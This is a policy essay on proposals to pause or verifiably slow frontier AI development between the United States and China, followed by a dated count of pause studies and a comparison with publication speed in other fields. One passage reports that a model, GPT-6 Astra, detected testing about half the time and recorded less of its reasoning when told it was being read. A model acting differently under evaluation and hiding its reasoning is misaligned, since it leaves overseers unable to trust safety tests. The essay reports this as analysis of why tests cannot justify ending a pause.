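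Chinese advisers still reject a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, at a forum in Hong Kong covered by Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. An AI that builds its successor without human help might well qualify, so he may partly agree with Amodei, who wants a speed limit on such self-improvement. But inspectors would find it much harder to recognise such a system than to count chips.

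At a summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a dialogue on AI risks, but the Free Press Journal reported in December that the status of both was unclear. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested at the Hong Kong forum that the two sides start by agreeing what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. That would commit them to far less than letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

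Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness might change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. In a small sign of this, Trump announced the guardrails while under pressure over a series of technical outages, which had already led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But attacks could also make governments want stronger models for their own defence. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under constant attack.

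### When would a pause end?

*Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, a June 2026 commentary by Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that a pause without exit criteria is merely a deferral. Anthropic had just conceded that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but had specified none of these. Hahn asks what alignment research would have to achieve, and how well researchers would have to understand the inside of a model, before training could safely resume.

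The hardwired pause would last about ten years rather than until some criterion is met. Nobody would have to judge when to end it, but it may end before anyone knows how to build the next models safely. Governments would also have to decide early whether to resume training, because once they had scrapped the old training chips, factories would need time to make new ones. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other for signs of a head start.

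*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, ties the start and end of a pause to tests. A developer that finds dangerous capabilities in a model pauses the related work, and other developers do the same once notified. They study the capability, add precautions and resume only when they meet set conditions. OpenAI did part of this alone in 2026. When GPT-6 Astra turned out to be extremely good at hacking, the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests.

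*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Tests therefore provide better grounds for starting a pause than for ending one, because breaking into a computer during a test proves that a model can do so, but good behavior may only mean that the model detected the test.

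Other proposals leave the decision to experts. Lifland would prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement asks for broad scientific agreement and strong public support. Someone would still have to decide whether the condition had been met. The country that expected to restart fastest would have a reason to say it had, and its rival would have a reason to disagree. The default would matter a great deal, because either country could end a pause that lapsed unless both renewed it, and either could indefinitely prolong a pause that continued until both agreed to end it.

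### The price of letting inspectors in

Hahn's other main objection is that states are currently far less willing to accept the burdens of verification than an AI treaty would require. The expense may matter less than the risk of inspectors learning secrets, since supporters of Plan A put verification at no more than 1% of the cost of a new data centre.

Experience inside the United States supports Hahn here. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not given full access, because protecting their intellectual property makes it expensive and annoying. Companies that hesitate over evaluators they invited would presumably resist Chinese inspectors much harder. Methods that reveal little, such as power meters, are therefore more valuable than their technical performance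 alone would suggest.

Hahn goes further and calls compliance strategically irrational for both countries. That is too strong as a general claim, because whether compliance is rational depends on how dangerous each government thinks the next models will be. But it does describe what both governments appeared to believe in 2026.

### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of an agreement often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and critics point to its record in response. The Washington Free Beacon notes that states ratified the treaty when there were five recognised nuclear powers, and that four more countries have since acquired nuclear weapons. It argues that American power did more than the treaty to stop the spread, because most allies believed the United States would defend them and gave up the idea of having their own weapons. South Korea and Japan are reconsidering now that they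 trust this promise less.

The number of countries that have acquired nuclear weapons is a weaker objection to a pause than it looks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed mainly with countries outside it, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test. A pause on frontier training could tolerate more outsiders, because few countries could assemble hundreds of thousands of training chips without American or Chinese help.

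The point about security guarantees is harder to answer, because a country that gives up frontier training wants protection in case a rival cheats, and nobody can provide that for the United States or China. Smaller states would at least have a reason to comply, since a country that broke the agreement could be cut off from inference-only chips.

The forum post *AI breakout time* favors a different precedent, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep Iran a safe distance from a bomb. The post attributes the deal's collapse to political pressures largely unrelated to its design, and describes China as a far easier partner than Iran. But a long pause would have to survive such pressures too. The United States left the Iran deal after three years, under a new president, and any ten-year pause would span at least two presidential elections.

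Hahn thinks the comparison fails for a deeper reason, which is that arms control managed the deployment of weapons, never paused physics research, and still took decades to build. This criticism applies only partly to the hardwired pause, because that pause restricts a product, the training-capable chip. It would apply in full if algorithms improved so quickly that governments also had to restrict research. In Mint, the Berkeley-led authors write only that the history of nuclear containment suggests an agreement is worth trying.

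### Amodei's refusal and the replies

On 30 November, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Only the first reason depends on what China does, and a verified joint pause would largely remove it. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If the answer is no, the disagreement is really about benefits and safety, and better chip monitoring could not settle it. Mowshowitz also writes that Amodei does not explain in the essay why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how the company would find out if it could not.

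Amodei's alternative is closer to a pause than his wording suggests. He would let the government block a company's training runs, as well as its releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Unlike a pause, the waiting period would have a set end, although a government agency could extend it.

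Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project the next day, welcomed the waiting period but considered it too short. The group's model suggests how much time such measures would buy:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic will try out | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
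| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late while research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland says the last is probably slightly too low. The longer waiting period is also modeled generously, on the assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the last row indicates that a short compute pause barely delays the result if it halts a large training run but lets researchers keep experimenting.

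Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", and says little about international agreements, whereas Lifland thinks this would take many years and probably a deal with China. Neither has a measurement to support his estimate. If researchers could define a criterion for ending a pause, they would also be much closer to knowing who is right.

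### What a pause would cost the economy

The Berkeley-led group argues that the economy would keep most of AI's benefits during a pause, because people would keep using existing models. Rodriguez agrees that businesses could keep finding new uses for them and that today's models alone could transform science and medicine. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. But the same article cites an index showing that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue. Those heavy users may have the most to gain from better models.

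These are arguments and opinions, not estimates. The group's article in Mint gives no figure for the cost, and no independent economist appears to have published one.

The cost of retiring existing chips early has a rough upper limit. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would have cost about $630 billion. Retiring them early would waste much less than that, because newer chips provide more computing for the money and owners replace chips every few years anyway. If inference-only chips took four years to arrive, many of today's chips would be near the end of their working lives by then.

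The larger loss would be the improvements that never came, such as new medicines and faster growth. Its size depends on the same forecasts as the danger. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years should think that a pause would give up an enormous amount and might prevent a catastrophe, while someone who expects slow progress should think both effects would be small. An economist could not estimate the economic cost of a ten-year pause without assuming how fast AI would otherwise improve.

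### Protecting the companies already in front

In Mint, the group warns that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. A pause would protect these companies from new competitors and save them the billions they would have spent training their next models. A company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman says his company's recent slowdown put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage would largely disappear if every company had to stop.

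Mikhailov suspects that the companies know this. She says they can make more money by selling the models they already have, and that a slowdown invites regulation of the open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and Chinese models that undercut their prices. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos objects to the companies' influence over the rules. She asks who would select the evaluators inside the companies, and argues that firms selling AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

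If regulators approved good open-weight models for the new chips, any chipmaker could offer them, and OpenAI or Anthropic could charge more only if their own models were better. If regulators excluded open-weight models because users can strip out the safeguards, a few companies would control nearly all legal AI. Those companies would also have a reason to lobby against ending the pause, which is another argument for setting the exit criteria before it starts.

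### Preparing without committing

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published an alternative that would not commit anyone to a pause. It focuses on AI systems that do AI research. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications or making further automation safer. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

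IFP is less certain of the danger than Lifland is. It finds good evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks, but in August independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. IFP therefore favours measures that would be useful even if the danger never materialised and would not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. It also worries that a frightened public could demand something worse, such as a broad ban on data centres.

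Six of its 23 recommendations concern verification. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would lead a consortium with industry to build and test the technology. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would set up their own programmes, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other side's cooperation. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work. That is a small fraction of what a pause would cost, and supporters of a pause need most of the same tools.

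If the government waits for a threshold, AI may cross it before officials can respond. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have, citing a trend in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In June, according to a Fudan University analysis, Anthropic cited a doubling time of about four months. Task length would grow a little over threefold in a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second, so the leading companies could pass a seemingly distant threshold by the next budget year.

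IFP also wants to use the American dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines and verification measures, while tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead. These two aims may conflict. A longer lead would give the United States more time to respond if China cheated, but China has treated such controls as hostile. When the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, three days before Xi asked Trump to coordinate on AI safety.

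## How quickly the studies are appearing

Between 2023 and early December 2026, researchers released at least 28 studies on how to pause or slow frontier AI or how to verify that others had done so. Nineteen of them came out in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a count of this research. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight earlier proposals but does not track how many appeared over time.

### A dated list

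The 28 studies come from English-language searches for "AI treaty verification", "AI pause or moratorium", "undeclared data centers", "US-China halt" and "pacing the frontier", and from the reference lists of papers found that way. The count includes research papers and reports whose main subject is stopping, slowing or capping frontier AI development, or verifying such a limit. It excludes forum posts, essays, open letters, scenarios, policy platforms, and papers on related subjects such as export controls. Each study is counted once, under its earliest known date.

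The oldest of these studies is a preprint by Mauricio Baker on what nuclear arms control could teach us about verifying AI treaties, dated to April 2023 by *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a broad review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University released a report on verification in July 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines whether self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses what an agreement should aim for and when it should end.

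Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, followed these with *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), and the paper on how long a pause between rival states could last. A fourth paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), matches Gan's description of another companion study about dividing compute between customers and research.

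| Date | Study | Approach | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Baker on nuclear verification | Policy and verification | Preprint |
| 2023 | *Coordinated Pausing* | Policy and verification | Institute report |
| November 2024 | Scher and Thiergart | Policy and verification | Institute report, later a preprint |
| June 2025 | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Policy and verification | Brief |
| June 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Policy and verification | Preprint |
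| July 2025 | Barnett and colleagues | Policy and verification | Workshop paper |
| July 2025 | Baker and colleagues | Policy and verification | Working paper |
| July 2025 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Policy and verification | Institute report |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Policy and verification | Preprint, later a conference paper |
| April 2026 | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Engineering | Preprint |
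| May 2026 | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Incentives | Preprint |
| June 2026 | *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | Policy and verification | Workshop paper |
| June 2026 | Cankaya and colleagues | Engineering | Conference or workshop paper |
| July 2026 | *How to Catch a GPU* | Policy and verification | Preprint |
| July 2026 | *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | Policy and verification | Preprint |
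| August 2026 | *The Closing Window* | Policy and verification | Preprint |
| September 2026 | Teague and colleagues | Engineering | Preprint |
| September 2026 | Fudenberg and Koh | Economics | Preprint |
| October 2026 | The Berkeley-led group | Several disciplines | Working paper |
| October 2026 | Gan on risk ceilings | Economics | Preprint |
| October 2026 | *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* | Economics | Preprint |
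| November 2026 | Gan on racing laboratories | Economics | Preprint |
| November 2026 | Gan on agreements between states | Economics | Preprint |

The other five studies are the 2026 papers that test whether power use and similar readings can reveal hidden computing. They count toward the yearly total, but the month each appeared is uncertain.

| Year | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December | Month uncertain | Total |
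|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2026 (to 5 December) | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

The rise from 6 studies to 19 is probably real. If researchers had been equally productive in both years, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The evidence that the pace picked up in the summer of 2026 is weaker. Ten dated studies appeared from July to November 2026, compared with four in the same months of 2025, but four of the ten belong to Gan's series. Counting those four as one project leaves seven, and chance alone would produce a split of seven to four or wider about a quarter of the time. The five studies without a month could only strengthen the evidence that the pace picked up that summer.

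### What the count misses

The total is a minimum. Gan's papers alone cite two other works that may belong on the list, by Shavit (2023) and by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025). English search terms miss most work in Chinese, which is a serious gap because half of the problem is what China would accept. Studies that governments or companies keep secret don't appear in any search. Search engines tend to favour recent pages, which would exaggerate the growth.

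Much of the thinking also appears in online posts and never becomes a paper. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026; it takes 82 minutes to read aloud. *AI breakout time* was rushed out to appear before Trump and Xi met in September. In October, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explained the research to people who want a slowdown for ordinary reasons such as protecting jobs, because almost no members of the public read the academic papers. Counting posts like these would raise the 2026 totals considerably, but the work behind each one ranges from an afternoon to months.

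Some papers are borderline. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) respond to the same September events as the economists and examine who has the authority to stop a dangerous AI system. They compare the problem with fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. The paper is not on the list because they write that nothing in it "asks anyone to slow down".

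### From event to paper

Several works appeared soon after public events. The table includes two blog posts to show how fast a group can respond when it doesn't have to write a paper, but the count excludes them.

| Event | Work that followed | Interval | Evidence of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement against superintelligence, October 2025 | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | About a month | Verification review of November 2024 |
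| The same statement | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | About seven months | None known |
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement, 28 July 2026 | Post by the AI Futures Project | 8 days | Its scenario *AI 2040*, published that month |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September 2026 | Fudenberg and Koh | 12 days | Another paper on research races, also from 2026 |
| The same essay | The Berkeley-led study | About three weeks | Start date not public |
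| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Gan on racing laboratories | About five weeks | The model, in papers from October |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November 2026 | Post by Lifland | 1 day | A few months of work on pacing |

These intervals measure how long the work took only if it started after the event. Fudenberg and Koh cite Amodei's essay on their first page. They don't say when they began, but they are unlikely to have built the whole analysis in 12 days. Their proofs use specialised mathematics for games in continuous time, and they had already written about two firms that watch and respond to each other's research. The essay probably gave them a timely application for tools they already had.

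The Berkeley-led group doesn't give a start date in its Mint article either. More than two dozen people at institutions in three countries wrote the study, which covers chip design, supply chains and arms control. Three weeks would be very little time for them even to agree on a text, so the work probably began before Amodei's essay. Neither study is therefore good evidence that academics can go from a question to a finished paper in weeks.

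A study's release date can be months later than the work behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* came out in the same month as the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, but they record visiting one of their sources on 20 May 2026, so they were working on the paper more than two months before the statement. Scher and Thiergart finished their review seven months before its preprint appeared. Dating it by the preprint would leave no studies in 2024 and make the growth between 2025 and 2026 look smaller.

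Six AI and chip companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and Gan produced a response in about five weeks. This was possible because much of the work was finished before the accord existed. Gan already had a model of how a laboratory divides its compute, extended it to several competing laboratories, and applied the result to the accord.

### Who writes them, and who checks them

Research institutes produced at least half of the dated studies released up to August 2026. University researchers then took over almost completely.

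| Authors | April 2023 to August 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes | 8 | 0 |
| Universities | 1 | 6 |
| Training or fellowship programme | 0 | 1 |
| United Nations advisers | 1 | 0 |
| Independent researchers and campaigners | 1 | 0 |
| Not clearly in one group | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight institute studies come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and four of the six university studies belong to Gan's series, so both counts are less broad than they look. The change still affects what gets studied. The institutes mostly asked what inspectors would need, while the economists ask whether anyone would let inspectors in. The table omits the five power experiments, which would add engineers, because they are not dated to a month.

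Few of these studies have gone through formal review, and none of the 28 appears to have been published in a journal. Scher and colleagues published the draft treaty in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference. The paper by Cankaya and colleagues carries the proceedings notice of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* was a workshop paper at ICML, and Barnett and colleagues also wrote for a workshop. Workshops usually accept unfinished work after a light review.

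Independent tests are rarer still. The clearest example is Kimpson's trial of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers. Its unfavourable result showed more about the limits of power monitoring than several favourable results from the method's designers. Nobody can test a treaty in the same way, but other researchers could rerun an economic model or repeat a search for data centres.

Informal review is more common, but a small group does much of it. Mauricio Baker and Aaron Scher, who between them wrote or co-wrote six of the dated studies, both commented on the underwater data centre paper and on *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. David Krueger, a co-author of the Berkeley-led study, also commented on the agreements paper. These reviewers are probably among the best qualified to find mistakes. But when several papers share an assumption, such as how many chips a violation would take,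 the papers' agreement may only mean that the same few people found it reasonable.

### Salaries, grants and fellowships

When papers appear depends partly on public events and partly on whether researchers have time to write them. Institutes can assign staff to verification for years, even when it is not in the news. Many of the early studies came about this way, and they were already available when politicians became interested. Cankaya and colleagues describe AI verification as a research agenda that emerged only recently, and point to three major works that set out its goals and open problems.

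University researchers can move to a new subject quickly if they already have salaries and flexible grants. The US National Science Foundation supported Fudenberg and Koh with a grant whose number suggests that it dates from 2024, well before chief executives were calling for a slower pace, so no one had to approve new money for their paper on pacing. Laboratory experiments are less flexible because they need chips, sensors and sometimes the cooperation of a data centre. More grants would therefore probably help engineering research more than theory.

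Fellowships and similar programmes bring newcomers into the field. Teague and colleagues studied underwater data centres as part of the Orion AI Governance Initiative, run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact. The question suited a short project because others had suggested hiding data centres on the seabed without seriously checking whether it would work, and the team could answer most of it through desk research. At least seven outside specialists gave them input. A programme like this can produce many such papers at once, each answering a narrow question, but it is poorly suited to funding years of testing on real hardware.

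### Gan's four papers

Gan alone added a series of four papers to the total, posting two to the preprint server in October and two in November. The server numbers papers in order of arrival, and the November pair are six places apart, so Gan must have submitted them almost together. Gan also kept revising the October papers. The text of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* now carries a November date, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* now cites both November papers.

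The papers build on the model behind Gan's game between states. In that model, a laboratory divides its growing compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later AI system less dangerous. In the model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from the bottom of Gan's capability scale to the top, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time.

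The October paper on risk ceilings examines whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly danger and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the laboratory put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. Development may take at most 30 months (18 plus the permitted 12). The regulator therefore could not keep both promises if safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

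Gan proposes keeping both promises through "learn-then-replay", in which the laboratory first does only safety research, then follows its original development schedule after a delay. Because compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to keep to that schedule, instead of half, and can spend much of the rest on safety. This works if safety research is about 21% more productive than the bare minimum, but Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured its productivity. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

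The paper on racing laboratories compares three competing laboratories with and without a common limit on capability research. In its model, the limit that is best for the three jointly would lengthen development from 18 to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The White House accord doesn't slow the race in the model, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed. Even if every laboratory had to put a quarter of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.

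Gan attributes most of the excess speed to the contest for commercial leadership, but that conclusion depends heavily on how Gan fitted the model. Gan assumed that racing laboratories devote half of their compute to capability research, found that impatience and shared danger explained only a small part of this, and attributed the rest to the contest. If development at full speed took less than about 13 months, no contest in the model could lead laboratories to devote that much compute to capability research.

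The shared model saves a lot of time, since each new paper needs only a new question and an addition to the model. But as evidence, the four papers are closer to one study with four applications than to four independent studies, because they can share the same errors. Their main figures come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week after the July statement. If that group misjudged the length of the takeoff or the danger, the error affects the whole series.

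### What AI contributed

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code for the calibration and simulations, and edit the drafts. Gan directed the work, checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. An economist would otherwise do these jobs personally or give them to a research assistant, so Claude very likely sped up the series, but Gan doesn't report how many hours it saved.

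Other papers use AI more sparingly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* was written by hand, with language models used for spell-checking, some copy-editing, literature searches and formatting. Its authors made every resulting edit themselves. Most of the time saved probably came from the searches, which would not help much with a proof or a simulation.

AI can also help readers check the results, if authors publish enough for them to work with. Gan provides web pages that run the models in a browser, so anyone can change the assumed growth of compute or cost of monitoring and easily see how much each affects the dates. Readers can't use these pages to test whether the equations describe real governments and companies, and doing the algebra faster won't provide the missing measurements of safety research or monitoring costs.

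## How the pace compares with other disciplines

Research can be fast in three ways: researchers respond quickly to an event, the number of papers grows quickly, or an independent test soon follows the first paper. In an independent test, somebody other than the authors tries the method or checks the claim against new evidence. Researchers studying an AI pause have responded quickly to events. The number of papers also seems to be growing quickly, as it does in almost any young field. Independent testing came quickly for one monitoring method, but nobody has tested a complete plan.

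| Field | From event to first paper | Growth of the running total | From first paper to independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pause studies | 12 days to about a month for the quickest, which drew on earlier work | From 9 to 28 studies in 2026 | Under a year for one way of monitoring power; no test of a complete plan |
| COVID-19 | A few weeks | From 19,000 to 125,000 papers in six months of 2020 | 11 weeks for one proposed drug |
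| Nuclear test verification | 7 weeks | No comparable count | Months for the first estimate of what a network could detect; 7 years for a nuclear trial of one way to cheat |
| Mathematics | Usually no triggering event | No comparable count; 44% more new preprints in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier | Often hours if a computer can check the proof |
| Science as a whole | No single figure | About 5% a year since 1952 | No single figure |

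### From an event to the first paper

On 27 December 2019 there were three known COVID-19 patients. The first papers appeared within weeks, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, and by the end of April 2020 there were over 19,000, about a third of them preprints. Fudenberg and Koh were at least as quick, releasing their paper on pacing 12 days after Amodei's first essay. Both they and the virologists could build on earlier work, which for the virologists went back to the SARS outbreak of 2003.

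Journals are much slower. In *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, Björk and Solomon (2013) used the dates printed on 2,700 papers in 135 journals, working back from the end of 2012, and found that papers took an average of 12.2 months from submission to publication. The average was 8.9 months in chemistry, 10.9 in physics, 13.3 in mathematics, 14.1 in social science and 17.7 in business and economics. At the business and economics average, a paper that Fudenberg and Koh submitted on the day they released their preprint would be published in March 2028.

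Those figures leave out any time a paper spent at journals that rejected it, but they date from a period when many accepted papers waited for a place in a printed issue. The wait after acceptance averaged 5.8 months, but only 1.8 months at journals that had always been open access. If economics journals now published accepted papers that quickly, their total delay would fall to about 12.5 months, most of it for peer review.

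Pause preprints should be compared with other preprints rather than journal articles, because economists have long released working papers before submitting them to journals. The gap between a preprint's 12 days and a journal's 17.7 months therefore doesn't show that pause researchers work 45 times faster than other economists. The COVID-19 preprints, which also appeared quickly, are a warning that such work may not reach a journal. Studies early in the pandemic found that only 5.7% had led to journal articles, according to *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, though many had not had time. But *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, which covers papers to the end of 2022, found that they were still less likely to reach a journal than preprints on other subjects, especially if they were posted from January to August 2020. It suggests that the early preprints may have been worse than usual,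 that some authors never meant to submit them, or that journals had run out of capacity.

The lack of journal versions means little for the 19 pause studies released in 2026, because few have had the year or more that publication usually takes. The nine older studies have had about that long, but several came from institutes, which often publish their own reports and need journals less than university researchers do.

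### Why growth from a small base looks steep

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases and found that the running total of publications across science as a whole has grown by 5.08% a year since 1952, doubling every 14 years. Recent growth is a little faster. NISO's *More, More, More! The Strain on Scientific Publishing* (2024) summarises a study in which the number of articles indexed in 2022 was about 47% higher than in 2016, or 6.6% more each year. Milojević, in an analysis for the OECD, puts the fastest growth just after the Second World War, when output doubled in nine years.

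The total number of pause studies grew by 211% in 2026, about 40 times the usual rate for science. Most of the difference is due to the small starting total, since a field with nine papers doubles when only nine more are published.

When papers appear at a steady rate, percentage growth slows as the total rises. The number of COVID-19 papers rose roughly in a straight line after April 2020, by about 17,600 a month. At that constant rate, the total would have grown by 91% in May but only 16% in October. Similarly, if researchers release another 19 pause studies in 2027, the running total will grow by 68% instead of 211%.

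Bornmann and colleagues dropped the first five years of each database's series because the growth in those years seemed to be an artefact. Under the same rule, a series of pause studies that starts in 2023 would have no usable growth rate before 2028. The present rate also could not last, because if yearly output tripled seven more times, researchers would publish over 40,000 pause studies a year.

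The rest of AI research is a more informative comparison, since it has benefited from the same public interest and software. New papers in the main AI category of arXiv, the largest preprint server, rose by 43% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026 (Contaldi, 2026). Pause studies rose from six in 2025 to 19 in 2026, whereas 43% growth would have produced about nine. If the underlying growth rates were the same, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time, or 13% if Gan's four papers count as one. Pause research has probably grown faster than AI research in general, but 25 papers over two years are too few to be sure.

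The choice of date can also distort a count of papers. In Peter Woit's blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), a quick search suggested that theoretical physicists had submitted 73% more papers in January 2026 than a year earlier, but the search had sorted papers by the date of their latest revision. The increase was 13% when papers were counted by original submission date. Gan's repeated revisions could cause the same error in a count of pause studies by moving October papers into November or later.

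### arXiv's surge and its cap

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. From 1 October, arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

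Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October. Contaldi had predicted from data on mathematics papers that the cap would have little effect. Mathematicians submitted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026, not counting those also listed under computer science. Two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in distinct authors. Only 23.5% of the 2026 papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so the cap could have displaced at most that share.

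Contaldi infers that the increase comes from many authors rather than a few prolific ones. This convincingly explains why the cap failed, but it does not show that more people are doing mathematics. If everyone who used to write a paper every ten months now wrote one every five, the number of distinct authors each month would also nearly double.

The cap may have affected pause research more than mathematics, because a few people write so much of it. Gan had two papers in October and two in November, the most the cap allows. There is no evidence that Gan had others ready, but future monthly counts of preprints may partly reflect arXiv's rules. According to The Decoder, arXiv also relies on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers in computer science, but not ordinary research papers. This could affect policy studies in particular, since a survey of verification methods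 could easily be classed as a review article.

AI tools probably explain much of the surge. It began between December 2025 and February 2026, after the release of models that can work on their own for long periods. AI help with writing was already common and had much less effect on the number of papers. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports that the share of papers with traces of a language model rose from 20% in 2024 to 87% in the first half of 2026. But astronomers still have to wait for observations, and Contaldi found only 14% more astrophysics papers in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 44% more in mathematics.

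Particle physics is a cleaner comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders. Theory papers grew by 4% in 2025 and 22% in 2026, while experimental papers grew by 14% and then 11%. If pause research follows the same pattern, economic models and treaty designs will increase faster than measurements on real chips, and untested claims will accumulate.

Estimates for individual researchers are less certain. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who started drafting with language models then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Critics cited by Contaldi object that the method dates adoption by the first paper that looks AI-written, which is more likely to appear in a month when the author is unusually productive. The 2026 study also found that complex writing, once a sign of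 a better paper, now tends to indicate a worse one. Readers can therefore no longer rely on polish when deciding which new pause studies to trust.

### What nuclear test verification spent 38 years on

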